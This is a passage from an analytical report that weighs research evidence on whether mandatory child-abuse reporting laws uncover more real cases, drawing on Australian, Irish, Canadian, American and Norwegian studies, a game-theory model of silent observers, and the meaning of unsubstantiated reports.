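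*Comparing Reports* covers reports, not confirmed cases, and Victoria's record on confirmed cases makes it harder to credit the law. In *Reports of child sexual abuse of boys and girls*, Mathews, Bromfield and colleagues (2017) followed the state for 20 years and found that positive outcomes, which include referrals to services as well as substantiated reports, rose nearly fivefold for girls and twelvefold for boys. Most of the rise came between 2009 and 2012, the same years in which Western Australia's substantiated cases doubled, but Victoria had no new reporting law. The researchers attribute the rise to a mixture of social, political and agency-related causes. Victoria's existing reporting duty may have contributed, because police and other mandated reporters made most of the extra reports over the 20 years.

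Victoria's average rate of reported children was about 35 per cent higher in 2009–12 than in 2006 and 2008. If Western Australia's substantiated cases had grown by the same proportion without the new duty, the agency would have confirmed roughly 215 cases a year from the five occupations. The law could then account for some 110 of the 327, compared with 167 in the simple before-and-after comparison. Its share is smaller still if confirmed cases in Victoria grew faster than reports, as they may well have done. The law very likely found some children whom nobody would otherwise have reported, but the "twice as many" figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

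Western Australia's rate for physical abuse, which the new duty did not cover, rose from 379 to 485 in 2009 and soon fell back. Mathews, Bromfield and Walsh attribute this temporary rise to publicity about the sexual abuse law. Victoria's rate also rose that year, by 13 per cent, so part of Western Australia's increase may have been unrelated to the law.

Over the seven years, Victoria averaged 2.8 times as many children in physical abuse reports as Western Australia. Mathews, Bromfield and Walsh think that Victoria's long-standing duty to report may have contributed strongly to this. But mandated reporters did not make a larger share of the reports in Victoria, as they should have if the duty mainly affected the people it bound. They made 37 to 55 per cent of physical abuse reports there. In Western Australia, the occupations with a duty to report sexual abuse made 40 to 57 per cent, although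 no law required them to report physical abuse. Whatever caused Victoria's higher rate therefore affects neighbours as much as teachers. It could be a habit of reporting that the duty helped to create over fifteen years, or a difference in how the two agencies record calls.

### Ireland without a duty, and with one

Mathews (2014), in *Mandatory Reporting Laws and Identification of Child Abuse and Neglect*, compared Victoria with Ireland, which had about the same number of children (1.15 million) and at that time no statutory duty to report. In a year, Victoria's agency received 5,870 reports of child sexual abuse and confirmed 989, while Ireland's received 2,962 and confirmed 209. Victoria therefore had about twice as many reports and 4.7 times as many confirmed cases.

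Less abuse does not explain Ireland's lower rate of confirmed cases. *The Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect in Ireland* (Hanly, 2020) cites a national survey in which more than one in eight men and one in five women had suffered some form of sexual abuse as children. Victoria was not unusual within Australia, where agencies confirmed sexual abuse of about 87 children per 100,000 overall, compared with 18 in Ireland.

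Victoria, which had a reporting duty, had more reports than Ireland, which did not, and its investigators also confirmed a higher share of them (17 against 7 per cent). Critics of compulsory reporting would predict a lower share. Within Victoria, investigators confirmed about the same share of reports from mandated reporters as from everybody else (17 against 16 per cent).

But the same figures suggest the duty cannot account for most of the gap. People with no duty to report produced 453 of Victoria's confirmed cases, more than twice Ireland's entire total. Western Australia also had no duty before 2009, yet reports from the five occupations alone led to about 32 substantiated cases a year per 100,000 children, compared with Ireland's 18 from all reporters. Ireland's figure may be lower because its agency investigated less, demanded more proof, or recorded as unconfirmed cases that an Australian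 agency would have called substantiated.

The comparison also depends on the year chosen. Victoria's 5,870 reports concerned 5,445 children, the number *Comparing Reports* gives for 2010, when reporting there had already begun to rise. In 2009, under the same law, the number of children was 3,832, which is 1.3 times the Irish figure, compared with 1.8 in the published comparison.

Ireland had asked professionals to report before it made reporting a legal duty. Hanly describes official guidelines from 1987 under which anyone who knew or suspected that a child was being harmed had a duty to tell the local health board. A 1998 statute protected people who reported in good faith. The comparison is therefore between a legal duty to report and a moral duty with legal protection for those who did.

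Since December 2017 Ireland has also had a legal duty to report physical abuse, neglect, ill-treatment and sexual abuse. By the end of September 2018 the child and family agency, Tusla, had received almost 9,500 mandated reports, 1,799 of them about sexual abuse, according to gov.ie's *Minister for Children and Youth Affairs welcomes first anniversary of full commencement*. The monthly figures in Tusla's *Monthly Service Performance and Activity Report December 2024* (2025) add up to 30,308 mandated reports in 2024, including 4,978 of sexual abuse.

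Reports of sexual abuse from mandated reporters have a little more than doubled since the duty's first months, after adjusting for the shorter first period. The increase doesn't look like the single step seen in Western Australia. Other referrals also grew, from about 3,400 in September 2018 to about 5,500 a month in 2024, so some of the increase probably reflects a general trend.

Ireland has shown that professionals send in many reports when the law requires it, but we don't yet know whether this has uncovered more abused children. Tusla closed 774 formal assessments of abuse allegations in 2024, but it does not say how many it judged well founded. Even that number would not be comparable with the earlier 209, because Tusla carries out these assessments only when it may need to warn somebody about the accused person.

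Comparing individual professionals avoids some of the problems with agency records. *Comparing Reports* describes an earlier study of primary school teachers in three Australian states. Teachers with a legal duty to report were more likely to have reported suspected sexual abuse at some point in their careers than teachers with a restricted duty or none. Teachers who knew that their school's policy required reporting were also more likely to have reported, so an employer's rule may have some of the same effect as a law. Laws may affect doctors less. For *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) surveyed paediatricians in the United States, which has reporting laws, and in Germany, which does not. They concluded that doctors' own inconsistencies influence reporting more than legislation does.

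### What Canadian adults remember

Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues (2018), in *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?*, used adults' own accounts of childhood abuse instead of agency records. They analysed the answers of 18,561 adults to a 2012 national survey, leaving out immigrants because any abuse might have happened in another country. Interviewers asked about physical abuse, sexual abuse and exposure to violence between partners before the age of 16. They also asked whether, before that age, the person had seen or talked to anyone from a child protection organisation about difficulties at home.

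Ontario introduced Canada's first reporting duty in 1965, and the last province followed in 1981. The table shows how many people in each group had contact with child protection.

| Born | Any maltreatment | All three kinds | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| In or before 1965 | 4.1% | 16.6% | 1.1% |
| After 1965, but no later than the year of their province's law | 8.6% | 22.6% | 0.7% |
| After the year of their province's law | 15.3% | 47.8% | 2.9% |

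Contact rose most among the people who had suffered most. Among those who remembered more than ten attacks such as punching, choking or burning, the share who had contact rose from 12 per cent in the oldest group to 44 per cent in the youngest. The samples are small, but we would not expect this pattern if reporting laws had mainly led social workers to investigate trivial complaints.

Contact also became more common among people who recalled none of the three kinds of maltreatment. After adjusting for sex, income, education, ethnicity and province, Tonmyr and colleagues found that among these people, the odds of contact were 3.1 times as high in the youngest group as in the oldest. Among people who had been maltreated, they were 4.2 times as high. Tonmyr and colleagues suggest that some of those who recalled none of the three kinds had suffered neglect or emotional abuse, which the survey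 did not cover. Another possible explanation is that agencies grew and saw more families of all kinds.

Even so, the wider reach does not seem to have made contact less accurate. About 32 per cent of Canadian adults report maltreatment of these kinds. If that share held in every generation, maltreated people made up about 64 per cent of those with contact in the oldest group and 71 per cent in the youngest. (Families whom the agency screened out don't appear in these figures, since nobody visited them.)

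The study compares generations, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate. Attitudes to hitting children, openness about sexual abuse and the size of child protection agencies all changed over the same decades, and older respondents had more time to forget a social worker's visit. The grouping by year of birth is also crude. A woman born in Ontario in 1960 counts as pre-law, although she lived under the law from the age of five. Such misclassification would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

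The people in the middle row came from provinces that passed their reporting laws later, such as Quebec, and many were still young children when the law took effect. Their higher rate might be an early effect of the duty to report. Tonmyr and colleagues think that Ontario's law influenced other provinces before they had their own, but the rate could equally have risen without any law.

In the survey, about 85 per cent of the maltreated people born after their province's duty to report began remembered no contact with child protection, which limits how much the laws can have achieved.

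### Duties on every adult

Every American state already requires some professionals to report, so researchers there cannot compare states with and without a reporting duty. They can still study whether it helps to extend the duty to all adults, which 18 states have done by Hanly's count.

Laws that require everyone to report apparently do not find more real cases of physical abuse. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (2017) covers 204,414 children reported to agencies as possible victims of physical abuse in 2013. States with such laws had neither more reports per child nor more confirmed reports. Non-professionals were more likely to report in those states. Reports there were less likely to be confirmed, and this difference was almost twice as large for reports from non-professionals.

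These results look inconsistent, because similar numbers of reports and of confirmed reports should give similar odds of confirmation. The likely explanation is that the comparison of rates missed a moderate difference, since it covers only about fifty states and territories. The odds are based on 204,414 children and take account of their individual characteristics. So the study is better evidence that universal duties bring in weaker reports than that they find no extra cases. It also covers only one year, and investigators in states with universal duties may require more or less proof than those in other states.

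Raz notes in *Preventing Child Abuse* that the study also found fewer reports from some professional groups in states where everyone must report. A nurse in such a state may assume that somebody else has already reported. That would be a serious defect in the law, because investigators confirm professionals' reports more often than other people's. But the states differed in many other ways, and nobody followed the same nurses before and after a change in the law.

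Hanly also cites a study by Palusci and Vandervoort, who found more reports in large counties with universal reporting duties. Most of the additional confirmed cases were neglect, and few were physical or sexual abuse. A universal duty may therefore help uncover more neglect, but little of the hidden violence that people usually have in mind when they argue for one.

The newer evidence comes from one team at Child Trends, an American research organisation. *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) uses national records for the 2019 fiscal year. The team found no overall relationship between how likely investigators were to substantiate a report and whether the state had a universal duty to report, compulsory training or anonymous reporting. In *Examining Mandated Reporting Policies and Reports Rates and Likelihood of Substantiation* (2025),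 Rosenberg, Williams and colleagues also examined the number of reports and penalties for failing to report, and again found no direct relationship.

These records include only reports that agencies accepted for a response, about 2 million of the 4 million referrals in a year. A universal duty could double the number of pointless calls without changing the results, if screeners rejected them. The lack of a link between universal duties and substantiation is therefore weak evidence that the duties do no harm, but somewhat better evidence that they do little good, since screeners should have accepted extra calls about serious abuse.

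Child Trends concludes that the policies do not help people recognise neglect, because in states with a universal duty to report, reports that alleged only neglect were less likely to be substantiated than other reports. But neglect may be harder to confirm whatever the law. The team's results for training are even harder to interpret. In states that require training, reports of other harms were more likely to be substantiated than neglect-only reports in the 2024 brief, but less likely in the 2025 abstract. Until the team explains the reversal, neither version is much evidence of whether training works.

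### Changing the observers and not the law

Legislators usually introduce a reporting duty along with training and publicity, so its effect is hard to isolate. The effect of a change in contact between adults and children, while the law stays the same, is sometimes easier to see.

When American schools closed in 2020, teachers still had a duty to report maltreatment but could no longer see most of their pupils. Reports fell, and the economists Baron, Goldstein and Wallace studied the drop. Abuse is unlikely to have declined so suddenly while families were shut in together, so the drop suggests that teachers had been making reports that nobody else made in their absence. It also shows that a duty to report does little when the people who have it cannot see the child. The drop does not measure how many abused children went unnoticed, because investigators would not have confirmed many of the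 missing reports anyway.

To give teachers more information about possible abuse, many American states now require schools to teach pupils to recognise sexual abuse and tell an adult about it. *Child abuse prevention education policies increase reports of child sexual abuse* (2022) examines how reports about children aged 5 to 17 varied with these laws between 2005 and 2019. Where a state required the lessons, school staff made 22 per cent more reports of sexual abuse. Reports from other people rose by 8 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The odds that investigators would confirm a report did not change.

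Suppose that school staff in a state used to make 100 reports, of which investigators confirmed 20. With 22 per cent more reports and the same rate of confirmation, staff would make 122 and investigators would confirm about 24. The added reports would be as good as the old ones. In Western Australia, by contrast, investigators confirmed 24 per cent of reports before the duty and only about 9 per cent of those added after it. A plausible reason for the difference is that the lessons improve the evidence. A child who has learned what abuse is can tell her teacher about it, and the teacher then has more to report than a change in the child's behaviour.

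The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from 1 to 48 per cent, so the true effect may be tiny. It also overlaps with the interval for other reporters, so the lessons may not have affected teachers more than other reporters. The lessons can only help children who are old enough to follow them and able to speak, so they would not help infants or people with advanced dementia.

### Which duties find more

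The evidence that reporting laws find more real cases is strongest for a duty on named professions to report sexual abuse, introduced with training and public attention. Reports rose sharply in Western Australia in the year the duty began, while reports in Victoria did not, and investigators in Western Australia confirmed more cases in the following years. The increase in confirmed cases was probably real, but probably smaller than the doubling in the published figures. Most of the extra reports did not lead to a confirmed case, so how worthwhile the duty was depends on how much those reports harmed the families concerned.

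The evidence is thinner for physical abuse, even though legislators wrote the first reporting laws to address it. Victoria receives far more reports than Western Australia, but nobody has shown that its reporting duty is the cause or that the extra reports are real cases. The Canadian survey's findings on the most severe violence are encouraging, but the survey cannot separate the laws' effect from that of half a century of social change. A doctor who sees a baby's fractured skull may need less legal pressure to report than a teacher with a vague worry about a pupil. If so, the duty would add fewer reports where the harm is most obvious.

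The evidence is weakest for extending the duty to report from professionals to every adult. Doing so seems to bring in more reports from people whose suspicions are less often confirmed, and any extra confirmed cases appear to be mainly neglect.

None of this research tests a duty as narrow as England's, which does not cover suspicion based on signs alone. England's duty should produce fewer weak reports than Western Australia's law did, but it depends much more on children telling someone about abuse. The American results on prevention lessons suggest that what English schools teach pupils about abuse could matter as much as the wording of the Act.

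## Harm that observers miss or do not report

Most Canadians who were maltreated as children and grew up under a reporting law remembered no contact with child protection. Such cases stay hidden because no observer saw a sign of harm, or because someone saw one and did not report it. A legal duty to report can only help in the second situation.

Agency records cannot separate unseen harm from silence, since neither leaves a file. Researchers have to ask the observers.

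### Asking the observers

*Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (NIS–4)* (Sedlak, Mettenburg and colleagues, 2010) describes the latest round of the American National Incidence Study, for 2005–06. The researchers recruited 10,791 professionals from 1,094 schools, hospitals, police departments, day care centres and other agencies in 122 counties. For three months these "sentinels" filled in a form about any maltreated child they met at work. The researchers also collected case data from the child protection agencies in the same counties. They applied the same definitions to every case, removed duplicates and checked whether the agency had investigated each child's maltreatment.

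Under the stricter of the study's two definitions, which generally requires demonstrable harm, an estimated 1,256,600 children were maltreated in a year, or one in 58. Agencies investigated 32 per cent of them. The looser definition, which also counts children who were endangered but not yet harmed, gives 2.9 million, of whom agencies investigated 43 per cent. Adding an extra month of agency data raised the 32 per cent by only about one point, so slow paperwork doesn't explain these low shares.

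The true share investigated is probably lower. Some children entered the study only because an agency had investigated a report from a neighbour, a relative or a private doctor, so they all count as investigated. Without them, the share falls from 32 to 26 per cent.

The federal government has run the study four times since 1979. No fifth round seems to have followed, so the best American figures describe children who are now all adults. In 2015 the government commissioned designs for a possible successor that would use existing administrative records, according to Research Connections' *Design Options for Understanding Child Maltreatment* (2015). APSAC (2023), an American professional society concerned with child abuse, argues that the field needs a new round.

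### Signs that nobody sees

The study's figure of 1.26 million is a minimum, because it cannot include harm that nobody noticed. The age pattern suggests that some of the missing children are under three. Children that young had lower rates of harm than older children in most categories, yet they made up nearly three quarters of American children known to have died from maltreatment, according to *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes* (Mathews, Yang and colleagues, 2017). Sedlak and colleagues suggest that professionals see less of children before they start school, which seems likely.

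Even the professionals who see small children report few cases. American childcare staff look after more than 7 million children but make less than 1 per cent of all reports, and their reports lead to 0.5 per cent of substantiated cases. Part of the reason is that staff do not report some of the harm they notice. Day care staff told the incidence study about an estimated 65,500 harmed children, but agencies investigated only a tenth of those. Day care staff probably miss a good deal of harm as well, since those 65,500 were only 5 per cent of the harmed children in the study.

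An observer's job also affects what she can see. Nearly every child in Norway gets free, regular dental care, so dentists can notice neglected teeth, but they have little chance of noticing abuse that leaves no mark on the face or mouth. Brattabø, Bjørknes and Åstrøm (2018), in *Reasons for reported suspicion of child maltreatment*, surveyed 1,200 of the country's public dentists and dental hygienists, who had sent 1,214 reports to child welfare services in three years. Two thirds of the reports mentioned missed appointments and half mentioned severe tooth decay. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned suspected sexual abuse, and about the same share mentioned physical abuse.

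Professionals might also overlook harm in better-off families. In the incidence study, children in poor households were more than five times as likely to be maltreated as other children. Sedlak and colleagues calculate that if this gap came entirely from closer observation of the poor, another 975,300 harmed children must have escaped notice, which they find implausible. Adults' accounts of their own childhoods suggest that hidden abuse on that scale is quite possible, but it is harder to believe that all of it would be in better-off families.

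### Noticed but not investigated

Among the children whom professionals noticed, the share that agencies investigated varied greatly with where the professional worked. The table uses the stricter definition.

| Workplace | Harmed children recognised | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Social service agencies | 18,000 | 91% |
| Public housing | 1,500 | 68% |
| Police and sheriffs | 152,200 | 53% |
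| Mental health agencies | 59,000 | 43% |
| Juvenile probation | 35,500 | 42% |
| Hospitals | 134,200 | 27% |
| Public health departments | 23,800 | 26% |
| Schools | 648,800 | 16% |
| Shelters | 12,800 | 14% |
| Day care centres | 65,500 | 10% |

School staff recognised half of all the harmed children and nearly two thirds of those whom no agency investigated, so schools matter most. The 16 per cent is a somewhat unfair measure of schools, though, because when a teacher and a police officer both noticed a child and the agency acted on the officer's report, the study credited the police. School staff also see a lot of educational neglect, such as persistent truancy that parents allow, and agencies investigated only 9 per cent of those children. Across all sources, agencies investigated 53 per cent of physically abused children and 55 per cent of sexually abused children.

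Surprisingly, agencies investigated seriously harmed children at almost the same rate as moderately harmed ones, 30 per cent compared with 29 per cent.

When no agency investigated a child's case, it may have gone unreported, or the agency may have screened out the report. The main study could not distinguish between the two, so Sedlak and colleagues ran two smaller ones. In one, they asked agencies' intake supervisors which cases they would accept, then applied the answers to the uninvestigated children. Agencies would probably have investigated 72 per cent of these children if someone had reported them, which implies that most were never reported. In the other, they gave sentinels written descriptions of maltreatment and asked what they would do. On average, only 23 per cent said they would not report the case, ranging from 6 per cent for sexual abuse to 35 per cent for educational neglect.

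These results are inconsistent. If professionals had reported 77 per cent of the harmed children they noticed, and agencies had followed their stated criteria, agencies would have investigated roughly 60 per cent of those children, but they investigated 26 per cent. The 60 per cent is a crude estimate, because the descriptions did not match the mix of cases that professionals see in practice. Either professionals report fewer cases than they say, or agencies turn away more.

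Probably both are true. A written description gives a teacher the facts, whereas in a real case she usually has a bruise and the child's explanation of it. Ticking a box also has no consequences for her. A fifth of school staff said their school did not let them report directly to the agency. Among those whose school did, only 54 per cent had ever reported a case while working there, compared with 87 per cent in law enforcement and 77 per cent in health agencies.

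Agency practice also made a difference. Agencies investigated 48 per cent of physically abused children where a state or regional hotline screened reports, and 65 per cent where only local offices did. Agencies that could offer assessment or services without an investigation investigated 23 per cent of harmed children, while other agencies investigated 38 per cent. Teachers and nurses are unlikely to have reported so much less often in just those places. Some of the uninvestigated children presumably got help another way, so the 26 per cent understates how many of the noticed children came to an agency's attention. The figure does not cover children whom nobody noticed.

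### Why people who suspect harm keep quiet

Dental staff are among the better-studied reporters. Hokstad, Virtej and Brattabø (2025), in *Factors that inhibit reporting of child maltreatment among dental health personnel*, reviewed 34 studies, mostly from Europe and Asia. In one, 42 per cent of suspected cases went unreported. In another, from the United Arab Emirates, the figure was 68 per cent, but the review does not make clear whether this is a share of the cases or of the dentists who had suspected abuse. In a Finnish study, 51 per cent had made a referral, and in an Indian one, 14 per cent had acted.

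The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, and the studies count different things, so these numbers show only that suspicions often go unreported. Some of the suspicions must also have been mistaken, so not every dentist who stayed silent was wrong to do so.

In two of the surveys in the review, researchers asked dental staff in the Emirates what would stop them from reporting. Al Hajeri and colleagues (2018) surveyed dentists, and Al Hashmi and colleagues (2021) surveyed dental assistants and hygienists. The table pairs answers that are similar but not identical.

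| Reason | Dentists | Assistants and hygienists |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing how or to whom to report | 60% | 43% |
| Fear of violence in the family | 60% | 27% |
| Doubt about the diagnosis | 55% | 32% |
| Fear of what the authorities' intervention would do to the child | 48% | not listed |
| Fear of a lawsuit or trouble with the authorities | 38% | 19% |
| Fear of violence from the family, or trouble with the parent | 28% | 49% |
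| Cost to the practice | 28% | not listed |
| The dentist would not accept the interference | not listed | 23% |

Many of these people feared for the child as well as for themselves. A dentist who thinks a report will lead to another beating may keep quiet to protect the child. The assistants also worried about the dentist they worked for, and staff have more reason to worry about their employer when the employer is the suspect.

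Of the 34 studies, Hokstad and colleagues cite 27 for fear of consequences, 25 for lack of knowledge and 21 for doubt about the diagnosis, but only three for distrust of child welfare services or reluctance to get involved. The low count may understate distrust, because people tend to choose from the reasons a questionnaire offers them.

Getting no answer to a report gives the reporter a reason to distrust child welfare services. Norwegian law requires the services to answer within three weeks unless the report is clearly unfounded. Brattabø and colleagues found that dental staff had received no answer to 19 per cent of their reports. For another 10 per cent, staff learned that an investigation had begun but not how it ended. They knew that the services had taken measures in 24 per cent of cases and dropped 21 per cent, and they did not know the outcome of the rest. Staff who get no answer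 might plausibly stop reporting, but the survey doesn't show this because it did not compare later reporting by staff who had and had not received an answer.

### What training has been shown to change

If ignorance and doubt stop people from reporting, training should help. The best evidence that it does is a randomised trial by Mathews and colleagues, which tested an online course on 762 childcare workers in Pennsylvania. The learner plays a teacher of four-year-olds, watches filmed scenes with children, parents and colleagues, and decides how to respond.

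The researchers measured knowledge with 21 questions on the legal duty to report. The trained group's average score rose from 13.54 to 16.19, while the untrained group's went from 13.54 to 13.59. Attitudes improved on all 13 items of a second scale, which covered commitment to reporting, confidence in the agency and worry about the consequences. Most of the gains remained four months later.

The trial did not measure actual reports. Its knowledge test did not ask the workers to recognise an abused child, so it provides little evidence about harm that observers miss. The untrained group took the course straight after its second test, so the trial could not compare trained and untrained workers after that. Earlier evidence was even weaker. Mathews and colleagues cite a review of studies from 1994 to 2005 that found 15 suitable programmes. Only three had a control group, and those three relied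 on participants' own accounts of what they had learned.

In the incidence study, 67 per cent of sentinels with some training in their current job had reported a case there, compared with 53 per cent of those without. Training may not explain the difference, because someone who has worked at a school for fifteen years has had more time both to attend a workshop and to meet an abused child. To find out whether training works, researchers would have to randomise whole workplaces, then count the reports that reach the agency and the share that the agency confirms. Childcare staff report so rarely that such a trial would need far more than 762 of them.

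### When several people know

Even a well-trained observer may keep quiet if she thinks somebody else will report. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Suppose N people all know that a father is beating his son, and one report is enough to stop him. Each of them gains b if the beatings stop, no matter who reports them. Anyone who reports loses c in time, trouble and fear, and c is smaller than b.

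A lone observer will report, because b − c is better than nothing. Two observers would each prefer the other to do it. If they cannot talk and nothing distinguishes them, the stable outcome is for each to keep quiet with some probability q, which must make reporting and silence equally attractive. Reporting is worth b − c. Silence is worth b unless the other N − 1 people all keep quiet too, so on average it is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives

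q^(N−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody reports is q^N, which is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table uses c/b = 0.25. Its last column differs only in assuming that each person has a one in five chance of noticing the beatings, independent of the others.

| Observers | Each keeps quiet (all know) | Nobody reports (all know) | Nobody reports (each has a 20% chance of noticing) |
|---|---|---|---|
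| 1 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 64% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% | 21% |
| 20 | 93% | 23% | 23% |

When every observer knows about the harm, adding observers raises the chance that nobody reports it, though never above c/b, here 25 per cent. When the signs are hard to see, adding observers helps a great deal at first. With up to seven, anyone who notices should report, because she cannot count on the others having noticed. With more than seven, observers begin to rely on each other, and adding more no longer helps.

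The reasons dental staff gave fit the same formula. Fear of the parents raises c. Doubt about the evidence and distrust of the agency lower b, because a report may achieve nothing. If observers think a report has only an even chance of helping, c/b doubles to 0.5, and the chance that ten people who all suspect the father stay silent rises from 21 to 46 per cent. If c exceeds b, even a lone observer stays silent.

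If the law names one of the ten, the boy's teacher, and she faces an expected penalty f for staying silent, she will report whenever f is larger than c, whatever she thinks the others will do. Even a small penalty may be enough, because the dilemma has other stable outcomes in which one person reports and the rest leave it to her. The observers don't know whose job it is to report, and they can learn this from a law that names the teacher.

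This arrangement may lead the others to stop watching. If the teacher misses the signs 30 per cent of the time and everybody else relies on her, the beatings go unreported 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 21 per cent for ten people with no duty.

If all ten have a duty to report, and the expected penalty f is larger than the cost of reporting c for everyone, they all report and the agency gets ten reports about one boy. But f is probably much smaller than c, because a prosecutor can rarely prove what somebody suspected and kept to herself. Each person's net cost of reporting then falls only to c − f, and the dilemma remains. If f is a fifth of c, the chance that nobody reports falls from 21 to 17 per cent. Western Australia and England make allowances for someone who reasonably believes that another person has reported or soon will. These allowances reduce duplicate reports,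 but they also make it easier for people to rely on each other.

The model omits, among other things, that teachers in the same school can ask each other who has reported, which removes the dilemma. It also omits that some people would report almost regardless of the consequences for themselves.

Some professional groups report less in American states where every adult has a duty to report. The model might explain this, but the link is conjecture. Neighbours and relatives could already report without a universal duty, so the law may not add any observers. In that case, the model would explain the difference only if the law made a nurse more confident that somebody else had already called. Researchers could test this by asking nurses in states with and without the duty how likely they think it is that somebody else has already called.

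## Unfounded reports and what they cost

A law that persuades hesitant observers to report will also produce more reports about children nobody has harmed. A screener has to read each one, and some end with a caseworker questioning a family that has done nothing wrong. It is hard to say how often this happens, because official statistics count reports investigators could not confirm, and some of those concern real abuse.

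### From referral to finding

In January 2026 the Children's Bureau, the American federal office that collects the states' records, released *Child Maltreatment 2024*, which covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2024. Agencies received an estimated 4.37 million referrals that year, according to Child Welfare Monitor, a blog whose author criticises efforts to scale back child protection. A referral is any call alleging maltreatment, and it becomes a "report" only if the agency screens it in. States counted 4,087,496 referrals, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026), and the Bureau estimated the rest because a few states do not provide the number they reject.

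Agencies screened in 47 per cent of referrals, which left 2,058,720 reports, and identified 532,228 children as victims. Dividing the number of victims by the number of reports does not give the share of reports that were substantiated, because a report concerns 1.8 children on average.

Referrals that are screened out are not necessarily false. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025) explains that a screener may reject a call because it contains too little information or because another agency is responsible for the child. In 2023 Alabama screened out about 1 per cent of its referrals and South Dakota 83 per cent. Some of the variation between states comes from differences in what they count as a referral. Vermont has the highest referral rate in the country, partly because its hotline also takes calls about truancy and juvenile delinquency.

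The next table shows what happened in 2024 to the children whose cases agencies looked into, using percentages that Child Welfare Monitor took from the federal reports.

| Outcome | Share of children | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 15.8% | The agency confirmed maltreatment or, in some states, found reason to suspect it |
| Unsubstantiated | 56.2% | Too little evidence under state law to conclude or suspect maltreatment |
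| Alternative response | 13.9% | The agency assessed what the family needed and made no finding |
| No alleged maltreatment | 11.8% | Nobody made an allegation about this child, who was usually a sibling |
| Other | 2.2% | Includes cases closed without a finding and reports judged intentionally false |

These percentages count a child again each time an agency looks into a new report about her. If each child is counted only once, about 18 per cent were victims. In over a quarter of the outcomes, either there was no allegation or the agency did not try to decide whether it was true. Where investigators did decide, they found about 78 per cent unsubstantiated and confirmed the rest.

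Even the 22 per cent depends on what state law requires. New York recently raised its standard of proof from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence", and Texas narrowed its definition of neglect. Maine identifies 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, but, as Child Welfare Monitor says, the true rate is unlikely to be more than ten times higher in Maine.

### Malicious, mistaken or impossible to prove

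An unsubstantiated report may be a lie, an honest mistake or an accurate account of abuse that nobody could prove, but only the first two count as unfounded.

Malicious reports seem to be fairly rare. Trocmé and Bala (2005), in *False Allegations of Abuse and Neglect when Parents Separate*, used a national Canadian study from 1998. Investigators thought the allegation was intentionally false in 4 per cent of investigations, and in 12 per cent of those where parents were fighting over custody or access. Anonymous reporters and parents without custody, usually fathers, were the most frequent sources of these allegations, which were most often about neglect.

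These figures are far below what some people involved in custody cases believe. The Department of Justice Canada's *Allegations of Child Abuse in the Context of Parental Separation* mentions witnesses who claimed that many litigants used false allegations as a tactic. Yet investigators judged only about 2 per cent of reports from custodial parents to be intentionally false, according to a later review by the department. An information sheet about the study from CWRP, a Canadian research website, indicates that investigators confirmed 40 per cent of allegations in custody disputes, more than three times as many as they thought were invented. A caseworker who dismisses an allegation because the parents are in court will therefore often be wrong.

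The 4 per cent still rests on judgements about intent. It probably leaves out careful liars, whose reports pass as honest mistakes, and may include a furious father who sincerely believes his story. American figures cannot settle the matter. Some states may record a report as intentionally false, but this is one of the less common findings and must fall within the 2.2 per cent of "other" outcomes. The true share could easily be higher.

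Most unsubstantiated reports are either mistaken or impossible to prove, and the file rarely shows which. A teacher reports a bruise, the boy says he fell off his bike, and no one saw what happened. The investigator records the report as unsubstantiated whether or not his father hit him. Other reports concern only a risk of future harm. Simpson, Fletcher and colleagues, in *False Allegations of Abuse and Neglect*, count 61,431 such cases among the 235,842 maltreatment-related investigations in Canada in 2008. If the harm never comes, the report may have been mistaken, the family may have been lucky, or the investigation may have helped prevent it.

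The American advocacy group NCCPR campaigns against what it sees as needless removals of children. Its *False Allegations* (2024) claims that nearly four fifths or more of the 3.1 million children investigated each year are victims of allegations that are "just plain false". Investigators do leave about four fifths of decided allegations unsubstantiated, but the 3.1 million include children about whom nobody made an allegation and others whose cases ended without a finding. An unsubstantiated allegation may also be true, since a father may have hit his son even if the investigator lacks evidence of it.

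### What later happens to unsubstantiated cases

Researchers have tried to get round this problem by following the children. Those whose reports were unsubstantiated apparently do not do much better in later years than children whose maltreatment the agency confirmed, as they should if most of those reports were groundless. Child Welfare Monitor cites five studies, published between 1994 and 2009, as evidence that a report alone predicts later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a confirmed one. In their titles, Hussey and colleagues (2005) asked whether substantiation was a "distinction without a difference", and Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake (2009) declared it "Time to Leave Substantiation Behind".

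Repeat reports suggest that investigators miss a lot of real maltreatment. Suppose that within five years agencies receive another report on 40 per cent of maltreated children and 20 per cent of others. If they receive another report on 35 per cent of the children in unsubstantiated cases, then three quarters of those children had probably been maltreated when first reported, since 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35.

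That calculation works only if the children nobody had harmed resemble children in general, and they probably don't. Families who come to an agency's attention are more often poor, and poverty is associated with later reports and slower development. If 35 per cent of these families would be reported again even when the first report was mistaken, nobody can tell from the follow-up figure how many first reports were true. After an agency visits a family, more professionals may also watch it and send in further reports.

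Services also complicate the comparison, but in the opposite direction. In 2023, 56 per cent of confirmed victims received services after the agency's response, compared with 20 per cent of other children. If the services helped, they would have narrowed the gap between the two groups' later outcomes. In that case the confirmed cases were more serious than the others, and substantiation was a better guide to seriousness than the follow-up studies suggest.

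The finding weakens both the critics' common argument that every unsubstantiated report accuses an innocent family and the defenders' common argument that such reports indicate hidden abuse. The research is just as compatible with reports that identify poor families in trouble. A report about such a family might justify an offer of help but not a criminal investigation.

### Whose reports investigators confirm

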